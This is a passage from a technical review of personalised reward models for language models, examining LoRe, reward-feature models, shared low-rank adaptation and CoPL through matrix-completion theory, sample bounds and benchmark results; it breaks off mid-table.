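Using features also keeps the number of unknowns from growing with the number of answers. LoRe replaces the 68,371 columns of PRISM's preference matrix with 4,096 features, and a new participant adds only $B-1$ free weights.

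### What the theory of matrix completion with features requires

Matrix completion with known features is called inductive matrix completion, because its predictions extend to new rows and columns. Jain and Dhillon (2013), in *Provable Inductive Matrix Completion*, give the example of a film service that knows its users' ages and its films' genres, and can therefore make predictions for a new user or a new film. The matrix of rewards has the form

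$$L = XZY^\top,$$

where $X$ holds the users' features, $Y$ holds the items' features, and only the core matrix $Z$ is unknown.

LoRe has no user features, so $X$ is the identity matrix. $Y$ holds the embeddings, and $Z$ has one row of 4,096 coefficients for each user. The rank of $Z$ is at most $B$, because each of its rows is a weighted average of the $B$ rows of $A$.

The theory is attractive mainly because the amount of data needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of items. *Fast and Sample Efficient Inductive Matrix Completion via Multi-Phase Procrustes Flow* (2018) puts the requirement on the order of $rn$ entries for rank $r$ and $n$ features, or about 20,000 entries for rank 5 and 4,096 features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is far fewer than a matrix with a column for every possible answer would need, but many more than the number of comparisons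 Bose and colleagues had from PRISM.

The saving depends on the quality of the features. According to *Fast Exact Matrix Completion* (2019), most work on the subject has assumed that the features are perfectly predictive. For LoRe, this would mean that each person's reward is an exact linear function of the embedding, so two answers with the same embedding would please that person equally. LoRe's embedding may be much less predictive than that, because it comes from a pooled reward model.

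Jain and Dhillon's proof that alternating minimisation recovers the matrix exactly also assumes that the measurements meet certain conditions. For LoRe, the comparisons would at least have to cover the relevant features, since a feature has no effect on the data if it never differs between the two answers being compared.

In practice, features are imperfect and choices are noisy. *Sample-efficient inductive matrix completion with noise and inexact side-information* (2026) notes that an earlier result with sharp error bounds under noise needed about as many samples as ordinary matrix completion, so it lost the advantage of having features. The paper studies whether a method can keep the smaller sample requirement under noise, and how the error grows as the features get worse. These results are for numerical entries, so they don't apply directly to LoRe's comparisons.

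### Results on simulated users and Reddit summaries

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets, repeating each experiment 20 times with different random splits. The next table shows accuracy averaged over seen and unseen users. The standard deviations are mostly about one percentage point.

| Test | Pretrained reward model | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | LoRe | LoRe's gain over the pooled model |
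|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 77.3% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.8% | 7.4 points |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 77.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% | 86.6% | 94.1% | 6.6 points |
| PersonalLLM, most similar | 83.2% | 93.2% | 92.4% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 2.8 points |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 examples per seen user | 56.8% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 5.6 points |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 examples per seen user | 56.8% | 63.7% | 63.1% | 64.1% | 66.5% | 2.8 points |
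| PRISM | 58.0% | 62.5% | 61.4% | 64.9% | 71.0% | 8.5 points |

On PersonalLLM, LoRe learned its basis from 1,000 simulated users with 45 comparisons each, then adapted to 1,000 other users with nine comparisons each. Its gain over the pooled model shrinks as the users become more alike, as expected if the gain comes from personalisation.

These users fit LoRe's assumptions unusually well, though. Their preferences are low-rank by construction, and their weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe. For the most diverse users, few-shot adaptation mainly has to identify which of the ten reward models a user copies, which four error-free yes-or-no answers could in principle settle. The choices are also easy to predict because each comparison pairs the highest-scoring of eight answers, under the user's formula, with the lowest-scoring. The experiment really tests only the assumption that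 a linear function of the embedding can approximate the ten reward models' scores.

The Reddit TL;DR test used real choices from 20 seen and 20 unseen workers, with 50 comparisons for each unseen worker. When Bose and colleagues raised the training comparisons per seen worker from 100 to 150, the pooled model improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by 0.9, which halved LoRe's lead. The pooled model evidently still had too little data. Each worker had about 2,000 training comparisons available, and it is unclear how much of LoRe's lead would remain if both methods used them all. LoRe led PAL by 1.1 points in one setting and 2.4 in the other.

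### What counts as an example in PRISM

After filtering PRISM, Bose and colleagues had 643 seen and 643 unseen users. They kept half of each person's conversations for testing. The other half gave an average of 3.84 examples per seen user and 3.87 per unseen user, though the paper doesn't define "example".

PRISM's structure narrows the possibilities. Kirk and colleagues report that conversations average 3.4 turns, with up to four answers in the first turn and two in each later one. The table shows what three conversations per person, half the usual six, would provide under different definitions.

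| Definition of an example | Examples per user | Total for 643 seen users |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison per conversation | 3 | About 1,900 |
| One comparison per rated turn | About 10 | About 6,600 |
| Every pair of answers within a turn | Up to about 25 | Up to about 16,200 |
| Figure reported by Bose and colleagues | 3.84 | About 2,470 |

Counting one comparison per conversation gives the closest match. It is closer still if we use Bose and colleagues' average of seven conversations per person, half of which is 3.5. However, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reports an average of six after applying the same filter, so the exact unit remains uncertain.

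### More coefficients than comparisons

About 2,470 comparisons is fewer than the 4,096 coefficients of a single basis function, so one linear function can generally reproduce every choice in the training data, whoever made it. It can do so even when two people disagree about very similar pairs of answers, because the embeddings are never quite identical. LoRe can therefore fit the training data without using the user weights to explain disagreement. This would probably be true even with one comparison per turn, since a linear function can usually fit arbitrary choices until their number approaches twice the number of coefficients, or 8,192 here.

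Adding basis functions makes the shortage of training comparisons worse. Bose and colleagues chose the number of functions by cross-validation from a range of 2 to 50, but don't report which number they used for PRISM. With two functions, LoRe has 9,478 parameters, or nearly four per training comparison. With 50, it has 236,950, or 96 per comparison.

Recruiting more people would help here, unlike in the classical method. Each person would add 3.84 comparisons and $B-1$ free weights, so the comparisons would outnumber the free parameters at about 2,900 people with two basis functions and about 19,500 with four. With five, they never would, because each person would add more free weights than comparisons. Having as many comparisons as parameters is also a lenient standard, because each comparison provides at most one bit.

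Estimating a new user's weights is hard even if the basis is perfect. Suppose the basis has two reward functions, and the reward differences they assign to each pair of responses are 2 apart. A weight estimated from four comparisons then has a standard error of at least 0.5, though the weight can only lie between 0 and 1. Four comparisons may show which function suits the user better, but they can't determine the weights in a mixture of five or ten functions.

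### Where the gain on PRISM could come from

LoRe, the pooled model, PAL and VPL all used the same pretrained embedding, so the embedding alone can't explain LoRe's lead. It may explain why so little training data was enough to learn anything. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) builds a reward basis by finding the main directions in which the embeddings of chosen and rejected answers differ, without knowing who made each choice. It then weights these directions using a small set of comparisons. If such a basis also worked on PRISM, LoRe's success there would owe little to collaborative filtering. Bose and colleagues don't test such a basis.

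LoRe may also have learned a better shared average than the pooled model did. The paper lists training settings for LoRe, PAL and VPL but not for the pooled model, which may have had less tuning. Shared models in other research scored close to the 62.5% of LoRe's pooled baseline, though on different test sets. Eldagla and colleagues got 63.3% on PRISM with a single shared direction in embeddings of the same size from a Skywork reward model. *PEBS* (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 21,474 PRISM comparisons, almost nine times as many as LoRe had, and reached 64.0% on people outside the training data. LoRe's pooled baseline scored 61.0% on unseen users alone, so better training might add about three points, compared with LoRe's gain of ten on those users.

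The constraint on the weights can keep a new user close to the average of the basis functions. But an average of linear functions is also linear, so a well-trained pooled model could match any benefit this brings. PAL has the same constraint and still fell from 70.8% on seen users to 59.0% on unseen ones.

That leaves the personal weights to explain most of the gain. Bose and colleagues report that accuracy on unseen users rose steadily with the number of comparisons in all three datasets. The basis was fixed at that stage, so the improvement must have come from the weights. But it may not have come from learning individual preferences. If the starting weights were poor for everybody, any user's comparisons would improve them. Giving each new user the average weights of the seen users, or the weights of another new user, would separate the two effects, but the paper reports neither test.

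LoRe also scored 71.0% on both seen and unseen users, which is suspicious because seen users should have an advantage, since their comparisons helped train the basis. Even the pooled model, which has no personal weights to estimate, scored three points lower on unseen users.

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code released by Bose and colleagues that may explain the discrepancy with the published results. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected text reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could then identify the chosen answer from the formatting alone. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They cite private correspondence with LoRe's developers that attributes the discrepancy to this error.

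This doesn't fully account for the published figures. The same clue was available for every user, so it should have helped the pooled model as much as LoRe, and both should have scored near 98%. If the error affected the published experiment, it must have been weaker there or have favoured LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues didn't rerun the Reddit TL;DR test. In that test, LoRe led the pooled model by only 2.8 points with the larger training set, although each new user supplied 50 comparisons.

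## Reward-feature models: how many raters, and how many comparisons from each

LoRe learned its basis from many people with a few comparisons each on PRISM, and from a few people with many comparisons each on Reddit TL;DR. A developer who can pay for a fixed number of comparisons has to choose between designs like these. Barreto and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, derived an error bound that favours collecting one comparison from each rater, the extreme form of the first design. The bound is sound, but a per-user reward model can't use such data to learn how tastes vary.

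### Variation within users and between them

Suppose $m$ raters, drawn at random from the population, each judge $n$ randomly drawn pairs of answers. A model $c$ has an average loss $L_S(c)$ on these $mn$ comparisons and a true average loss $L_{\mathcal D}(c)$ over all users and all pairs. Barreto and colleagues cap the usual penalty for improbable choices and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

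$$\big|L_{\mathcal D}(c)-L_S(c)\big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much the loss varies across a single user's comparisons, averaged over users. $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average loss varies across users, and is high when a model predicts most users' preferences well and a minority's badly.

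The number of comparisons per rater, $n$, divides only $V_{\text{within}}$. More comparisons from the same raters measure the model's loss on those raters more exactly, but they don't show whether those raters resemble everyone else. As $n$ grows, the bound approaches a constant that only more raters can reduce.

For large $m$, and a total budget of $k=mn$ comparisons, the bound is close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2g\,\big(V_{\text{within}}+n\,V_{\text{between}}\big)}{k}},$$

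which is smallest when $n=1$. The table shows the exact bound for 10,000 comparisons at 95% confidence. The variances are made up for illustration, with 0.05 within users and 0.01 between them.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.012 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.0074 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0068 |

Spreading a fixed number of comparisons over 10,000 raters instead of 100 reduces the bound to about a sixth. With 100 raters, even unlimited comparisons from each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042. However, halving the number of raters and asking each for two comparisons instead of one raises the bound by only a tenth.

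### A single comparison fits any reward basis

Barreto and colleagues propose a reward-feature model, which uses the same linear reward as PReF, with unrestricted user weights. Suppose a rater gives only one comparison, and let $z$ be the chosen answer's scores on the reward basis minus the rejected answer's. If the rater's weights are $tz$, the reward difference is $t\lVert z\rVert^2$. Training can increase $t$ without limit, so the loss on that comparison shrinks towards zero. This is true for any basis that gives the two answers different scores, even one made of random functions.

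For example, suppose a rater chooses an answer that is one point more thorough and one point less warm than the other. Weights of 3 on thoroughness and −3 on warmth give a reward difference of 6, so the model predicts the choice with 99.8% probability. Features that counted commas and vowels would fit the choice equally well if the answers differed by one point on each.

Penalising large weights doesn't help. With a penalty of $\gamma\lVert w\rVert^2$, the best total the model can reach depends only on the length of $z$, which is the same as the length of $-z$. The total would have been the same if the rater had picked the other answer, so the choice has no effect on which basis fits best. LoRe's constraint on the weights doesn't help either, because a basis made of any function and its negative can fit each rater's single choice by giving that rater whichever of the two ranks their chosen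 answer higher. Eldagla and colleagues pull weights towards a shared average, and single comparisons can inform that average, but a pooled model would learn it too.

Without a penalty, a rater's weights can generally fit as many choices as there are basis functions, whatever the basis. With 32 functions, the number Barreto and colleagues use in most of their comparisons with other methods, a rater's first 32 choices need not constrain the basis at all.

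### Why the bound doesn't contradict this

The bound applies to a single model, fixed before anyone collects the data. Like a poll's margin of error, it describes how well a sample represents the population. It is therefore a good guide to how large a test set should be, provided that each test user has already supplied the comparisons needed to fit their weights.

Training searches many models for the one that fits best, so Barreto and colleagues cover it with a second theorem, in which $g$ becomes $\ln(2|\mathcal C_\alpha|/\delta)$. Here $|\mathcal C_\alpha|$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the search to within $\alpha$. In a per-user reward model, each user has their own weights, so each user added to the population multiplies this number. If a user has five weights and each can take ten distinguishable values, the logarithm grows by 11.5 per user. If each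 draw of a rater supplies one comparison, the theorem's bound then stays above 1, the largest possible loss, until there are about 15 comparisons for every user in the population.

The advice also assumes that developers draw raters with replacement, so the same person can be picked more than once. In a small population this would produce many comparisons per person, but 10,000 draws from a million people would yield only about 50 pairs of comparisons made by the same person.

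Barreto and colleagues suggest a way to apply the theorem to few-shot adaptation. For each training comparison, the system would fit the rater's weights to a separate batch of that rater's comparisons. The weights would then no longer be free parameters, and the theorem would also cover new users. But Barreto and colleagues use batches of 10 or 30 for adaptation, so "one comparison per rater" would require 11 or 31 comparisons from each rater.

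### What a second answer reveals

If a dataset has only one comparison per rater, it is effectively anonymous, because the rater IDs don't link any comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that even the population's average reward can't be recovered from anonymous preferences. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A by a reward difference of 5, and 60% prefer answer B by 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 47% of choices go to A. The same would be true if everyone preferred B by 0.12. Yet the average reward in the first population favours A by 0.8.

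Repeated questions reveal more, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. They code a choice as +1 or −1 and write $\tau$ for the part of the disagreement on a question that comes from stable differences between people. Single answers from different people leave $\tau$ undetermined unless everyone agrees. If the same people answer the same question twice, it equals the covariance of their two answers:

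$$\tau=\operatorname{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)},Y^{(2)}\big)=2\,\big(D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person contradicts themselves. On an evenly split question with two firm camps, these are 50% and 0%, so $\tau$ is 1. If everybody is torn, both are 50% and $\tau$ is 0. Two answers per person can therefore separate the two explanations of an even split that pooled data confuse.

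The formula assumes that a person's second answer depends on their taste but not on their first answer. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make indecision look like a firm preference. Saravanan and colleagues also show that developers can't use repeated questions to measure how many people would rather not choose, and can learn this only by letting raters abstain. They checked these results on synthetic data with three kinds of disagreement, where the right response was to ignore it, personalise, or ask a further question. A rule based on single answers did little better than chance, and only the combination of repeats and abstentions reliably identified all three.

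Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. According to the survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that choices between two answers can mix the preferences of different groups in ways that nobody can separate without further structure or richer feedback.

A reward basis has to capture how people's answers to different questions correlate, so asking one person two different questions is more useful than asking the same question twice. If people who choose the shorter answer to one question tend to do so on another, their choices have a positive covariance. A penalty on the weights lets training use this pattern, because a basis in which both choices point in the same direction can fit them with smaller weights. In principle, two comparisons per rater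 could therefore be enough to learn something about the basis. The data would still be thin, because a fixed pool of 100 questions contains 4,950 pairs, and 5,000 raters who answered two questions each would provide about one rater per pair.

A single comparison from each rater could also be informative if the Bradley–Terry formula held exactly and the developer knew the relevant features and the general shape of the distribution of tastes. Disagreement among raters would then move the average choice probabilities closer to 50% in a predictable way across questions. But an error in the assumed formula could produce the same pattern as a difference in taste.

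### When more users don't help

One result for ideal-point models, which include PAL-A, is much more pessimistic. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, consider items with $d$ coordinates and a rule for measuring distance that all users share but the developer doesn't know. They prove that if each user supplies $d$ or fewer comparisons, the developer generally can't learn anything about the rule from the data, even with infinitely many users and even if users report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal than the other.

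The reason is the same as for a single comparison in a reward-feature model. Each new user provides at most $d$ equations but adds $d$ unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal point. For any wrong distance rule, some choice of ideal points therefore reproduces every answer.

When each user makes more than $d$ comparisons, their answers can be combined to learn the distance rule. *One for All* (2022) gives conditions under which the rule and every user's ideal point can be identified together. The rule has $d(d+1)/2$ unknowns, however many users there are. For 768-dimensional embeddings and 1,000 users, counting unknowns gives a minimum of 1,063 numerical answers per user.

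Wang and colleagues found an exception for items that fall into groups, each of which varies along only a few dimensions. Users can then answer a few questions within one group, and the algorithm learns the distance rule for each group and combines the results. Chatbot answers might have this structure if, for example, answers to coding questions differ in only a few ways that matter to people. PAL instead avoids the problem by restricting ideal points to mixtures of a few prototypes.

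The impossibility theorem may also be too pessimistic for a well-designed survey. Its alternative ideal points can depend on which questions each user received, but real tastes can't if researchers assign the questions at random. A method that treats users as random draws from one population can use this fact, while a method that fits every user's weights freely can't. With the first method, two comparisons per user can be informative even when there are more than two dimensions.

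### Raters built from 13 features

Barreto and colleagues used a very different design from one comparison per rater. They took 60,829 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable features, which gives 8,192 possible raters. The features included the length of the answer, alliteration, and the shares of vowels, adverbs, and synonyms of words in the prompt. Each rater always chose the answer with the higher total over the 13 features, counting disliked features as negative.

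Barreto and colleagues trained Gemma 1.1, a language model with 2 billion parameters, to learn its own basis from the text, without giving it the features. In the standard set-up, 60 raters supplied the training choices, and each rater had a 70% chance of liking each feature. Training used 6,000 batches of 32 comparisons, or about 3,200 comparisons per rater. Barreto and colleagues then froze the basis, fitted weights for 500 new users and tested the model on 985 other pairs.

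| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy with 32 learned functions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

The pooled model, which ignores who the user is, scored 62.6%. Adaptation beat it by eight points with ten comparisons but did worse with five or fewer. This matters for chatbot data, where people often supply no more than that. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy rises by almost 12 points between five comparisons and ten, after rising by only four between one and five. The figure for 30 comparisons is uncertain, with a 99% confidence interval of about eight points either way.

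Accuracy on new users rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100, as the bound predicts. But Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so the total number of comparisons grew while the number from each rater stayed roughly the same. The experiment shows that more raters are better than fewer when each supplies plenty of data. It doesn't test whether 3,200 comparisons from each of 60 raters are worse than one comparison from each of 192,000.

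In another experiment, the training raters differed systematically from the new users in how likely they were to like each feature. Both models lost accuracy, but the pooled model lost much more. The reward-feature model could partly correct for the unrepresentative raters because it still fitted weights for each new user.

Barreto and colleagues also tested whether better predictions led to better answers. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 candidate answers to each test prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. After being adapted on 30 comparisons, the reward-feature model selected answers that the simulated users preferred to the pooled model's selections, and its advantage grew with the number of candidates.

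### Does the basis need to know who chose what?

To test whether rater identities helped, Barreto and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the trained pooled model and fitted that layer to each new user. With ten comparisons, the adapted model scored 62.9%, practically the same as the pooled model's 62.6% and well below the reward-feature model's 70.5%. They conclude that features learned without telling raters apart don't capture how people differ.

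However, the test changes both the features and the number of coefficients fitted per user, which is 1,024 for the pooled model and 32 for the reward-feature model. Ten choices are far too few to estimate 1,024 coefficients, so the pooled features might contain information about how people differ even if the fitting procedure couldn't recover it. Reducing the pooled features to their 32 main directions before fitting would have been a fairer comparison. This matters for LoRe, which assumes that a linear map can extract people's differences from a pooled model's embedding.

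A second alternative did even worse. It kept Gemma frozen and trained a small neural network on top of it, together with the user weights. With ten comparisons, the version with three hidden layers scored 55.4% and the version with five scored 52.4%. Even with 100 comparisons, neither reached 58%. The frozen embedding may have lacked the necessary information, or the small network may have been hard to train.

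Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, performed at about chance level when they read ten choices by a user who liked vowels and predicted the next. A liking for vowels is an unusual thing to look for, so this result provides little evidence about ordinary preferences. When the choices instead followed GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, the models scored between 62% and 64%, but Gemini did no better with the ten examples than without them.

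The reward-feature model scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5% on four simulated users from the UltraFeedback data that Poddar and colleagues had used for VPL. Both models had seen these users in training, and the two tests chose each user's examples slightly differently. So the much larger gains on the 13-feature users are not evidence that a linear reward beats VPL's encoder.

### Reward models in the place of people

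Simulated likes and dislikes guarantee that the reward is a weighted sum. To remove that guarantee, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They treated each model in turn as a new user with 50 comparisons and trained on the others. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model and the refitted last layer in most cases.

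The test is harder than the usual PersonalLLM simulation because the basis comes from seven or nine raters, and no combination of them is guaranteed to reproduce the one left out. But Barreto and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority. This selection favours personal models, so the results can't give a realistic estimate of their benefit.

Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people because these reward models are pooled. That is plausible, but Eldagla and colleagues found no such advantage when they fitted a similar model to real annotators' choices.

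### Low rank in the parameters instead of the rewards

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, give each person many more parameters than a reward-feature model does. Their method builds on LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large model by adding a low-rank matrix to its existing weight matrices. For user $i$, the addition is

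$$\Delta\Theta_i = B\,W_i,$$

where $B$ has $d_1$ rows and $k$ columns and is the same for everybody, and $W_i$ has $k$ rows and $d_2$ columns and belongs to the user. If the additions for all users stand side by side in one matrix, its rank is at most $k$.

The users' rewards need not have rank $k$, however. For small changes to the model, the reward is approximately

$$r_i(x,y)\approx r_0(x,y)+\big\langle B^\top G(x,y),\,W_i\big\rangle,$$

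where $r_0$ is the reward before fine-tuning, $G$ is its gradient with respect to the weight matrix, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. This is again a weighted sum of shared functions, but there are $k\,d_2$ of them. With $k=8$ and $d_2=4{,}096$, a user has 32,768 personal numbers for a single weight matrix, compared with six or eight weights in PReF. For larger changes the reward isn't linear in these numbers at all.

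Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the language model trained on each user's learned reward. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the reward it loses compared with a target such as the user's ideal model is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}\left(\frac{d_1}{N}+d_2\right)+\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_{\text{tail}}}{N}}+b_i},$$

for $N$ users with $n$ comparisons each. $\Sigma_{\text{tail}}$ measures how much of the users' true differences a rank-$k$ matrix misses, and $b_i$ is the squared error of that approximation for user $i$. The constants grow when tastes don't spread well over all $k$ shared directions.

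Adding users reduces the data each must supply to learn $B$ (the $d_1/N$ term), but the $d_2$ term remains because each user must supply enough data to learn their own $W_i$. In the example above, with $d_1$ also at 4,096 and 1,000 users, $k(d_1/N+d_2)$ is about 32,800. Fine-tuning the whole matrix separately for each user would replace this with $d_1d_2$, or 16.8 million, which is about 500 times larger. Even so, 32,800 is thousands of times more than ten comparisons. No amount of data removes $b_i$, so the error persists for a user whose taste lies outside the shared directions, as with the prototypes in PAL.

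Liu and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on people with a lot of data, the five most active workers in Reddit TL;DR. Each worker supplied 5,373 comparisons for training and another 1,238 for testing. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the method predicted 74.65% of choices, against 73.25% for the best competitor. On GPT-J with 6 billion, it predicted 66.93%, against 66.13%. With 6,190 test comparisons in total, each score has a standard error of between 0.5 and 0.6 points, so the second gap could easily be chance. The method's scores also come from its best variant, which was different for each language model.

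These scores come from the same five workers who supplied the training data. With the variances assumed earlier, Barreto and colleagues' bound for five raters is 0.52 on a loss that ranges from 0 to 1, so the experiment provides almost no evidence of how well the shared directions would suit anyone else.

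## CoPL: collaborative filtering on a graph of users and responses

*CoPL* (Collaborative Preference Learning; Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the film service's idea of finding people who made the same choices about the same items. It links users to the responses they judged and infers each user's taste from these links alone, without using any text. It then trains a language model to apply those tastes to new responses. In the experiments, eight comparisons per person were enough, but several people had judged each pair.

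### From comparisons to a graph

The graph has a node for every user and every response. When a user chooses one response over another, CoPL adds a positive edge from the user to the chosen response and a negative edge to the rejected one. Each node starts with a vector of 512 random numbers. Four layers of message passing then update the vectors. In each layer, CoPL computes for user $u$

$$m_u = W_{\text{self}}\,e_u+\sum_{r\in N_u^+}\frac{W_1e_r+W_2(e_r\odot e_u)}{\sqrt{|N_u^+||N_r^+|}}+\sum_{r\in N_u^-}\frac{W_3e_r+W_4(e_r\odot e_u)}{\sqrt{|N_u^-||N_r^-|}},$$

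where $e_u$ and $e_r$ are the current vectors of the user and a response, $N^+$ and $N^-$ are a node's neighbours along positive and negative edges, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. All users share the matrices $W$. The square roots weaken messages from responses that many people chose or rejected. A nonlinear function of $m_u$ gives the user's new vector, and responses update in the same way from the users who judged them.

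After the last layer, a user's score for a response is the inner product of the user's vector and the response's vector. Training adjusts the matrices and the starting vectors to make the observed choices more probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

Recommender systems already used this technique. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes classical matrix factorisation as a one-layer special case of it. In the usual version, which *ASPIRE* (2026) sets out, an edge records only that a user interacted with an item. CoPL also has negative edges, which record the responses a user turned down. In one experiment, the graph model correctly predicted 85% of held-out choices with negative edges and 73% without them. Keeping the negative edges but removing the trained matrices and the nonlinear function lowered accuracy only to 81%, so adding and subtracting along the edges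 accounts for much of the model's accuracy.

### A small graph by hand

Choi and colleagues give an example with three users and eight responses. User 1 chose a over b and c over d. User 2 chose c over d and e over f. User 3 chose e over f and g over h. Users 1 and 3 have no response in common.

This simplified version of the arithmetic leaves out the trained matrices and has two steps per round. First, each response's vector becomes the sum of the vectors of users who chose it, minus the sum for users who rejected it. Then each user's vector becomes the average of the vectors of the responses they judged, with the rejected ones negated. Two such rounds correspond to CoPL's four layers.

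The users start at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so the three numbers in any later vector show how much of it came from each user. In the first round, a becomes (1, 0, 0), c becomes (1, 1, 0), and b and d become the negatives of these. User 1's new vector is therefore

$$\tfrac14(a-b+c-d)=(1,\;0.5,\;0).$$

The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of users 1 and 3, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

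| Stage | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Similarity of users 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| After one round | (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.20 |
| After two rounds | (1.25, 1, 0.25) | (1, 1.5, 1) | (0.25, 1, 1.25) | 0.62 |
| After two rounds, without user 2's choice between e and f | (1.5, 1, 0) | (2, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

By the second round, part of user 3's vector has reached user 1's through user 2. The graph can now predict user 1's choice between g and h, a pair that only user 3 has judged. In that round g has the vector (0, 0.5, 1) and h has its negative, so their scores for user 1 are 0.75 and −0.75, and user 1 should choose g about 82% of the time. If user 2 had preferred f to e, and so disagreed with user 3, the same calculation would give about an 82% chance that user 1 chooses h.

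If user 2 had never compared e with f, the graph would lose the two edges that were the only link between its halves, and user 1's third number would stay at 0 after any number of rounds. User 1's scores for g and h would both be 0, so the prediction would be 50%. CoPL itself starts with random vectors, so its prediction would depend on those starting values, because the data leave disconnected blocks undetermined, as in the classical method.

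The chain of reasoning also depends on how informative its comparisons are. Users 1 and 2 both chose c over d, but if everybody prefers c to d, their agreement is no evidence that they have similar tastes.

### From the graph to a reward model

The graph has no vector for a response that nobody has judged, so it can't score a chatbot's next answer. For this, CoPL trains a language model that reads the response and uses the graph's vector for the user. It adds small LoRA modules, called experts, to the model's weight matrices:

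$$\Delta W_u = A_sB_s+\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,A_iB_i.$$

The first module, $A_sB_s$, is used for every user. A small network, the gate, uses the user's vector to select one of the other eight modules and gives the rest zero weight. The vector therefore affects the reward only through which module the gate selects at each layer and the weight it gives that module. In the experiments, users with the same simulated taste tended to get the same module.

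The graph accounts for more of CoPL's accuracy than the experts do. With four groups of users, replacing the graph's vectors with ordinary trainable ones lowered accuracy from 62.6% to 56.8%, little better than a pooled model. Accuracy fell only to 62.3% when Choi and colleagues kept the graph's vectors but fed them to the language model as an extra input instead of using experts.

### Placing a new user

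A new user compares a few pairs that the graph already contains. CoPL finds the seen users who chose at least one of the same responses, and gives the new user a weighted average of their vectors. The weight of each neighbour $u$ depends on how well the graph's scores for that neighbour predict the new user's choices $D_*$:

$$w_u\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{(a\succ b)\in D_*}\log\sigma(s_{u,a}-s_{u,b})\Big).$$

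Suppose the new user makes two choices, and the graph gives probabilities of making the same choices of 0.8 and 0.7 for one neighbour, 0.7 and 0.7 for a second, and 0.1 and 0.7 for a third. The products are 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07. If $\kappa$ is 1, the weights are 50%, 44% and 6%. The experiments set $\kappa$ to 0.07, which raises each product to roughly the fourteenth power and makes the weights 87%, 13% and practically zero, so the new user is modelled almost entirely on the best-matching neighbours.

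Weighted averaging takes no training, and with four groups and 16 comparisons from each new user it reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for an unweighted average and 59.2% for fitting a new vector by gradient descent. Gradient descent may have done worse because a fitted vector can end up far from the vectors the gate and experts were trained on, while an average stays among them.

The method can't place a new user who has judged only pairs on which everybody agrees. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest fixing it by choosing which questions to ask. The method also requires new users to answer questions from the original survey, because the graph has no scores for anything else.

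### Results with few comparisons per user

All the experiments used simulated users, with 10,000 in the main tests. In the two-group version of UltraFeedback-P, half the users judged answers only by helpfulness and half only by honesty, and each user made eight comparisons. The four-group version added instruction-following and truthfulness, and each user made 16 comparisons. For Reddit TL;DR, half the users preferred short summaries and half long ones, and each user made eight comparisons. Each PersonalLLM user had an individual mixture of four reward models and made 16 comparisons.

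Each test also had an uneven version, in which users made between 1 and 15 comparisons, or between 1 and 31, with the same average. The oracle consists of a separate reward model for each group, trained with the true group memberships and the group's answers to the entire survey. The table shows accuracy on new pairs of responses for users seen in training, with the 2-billion-parameter language model Gemma.

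| Test | Pooled model | VPL | PAL | CoPL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 8 each | 61.8% | 61.1% | 60.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Two groups, uneven | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 64.5% |
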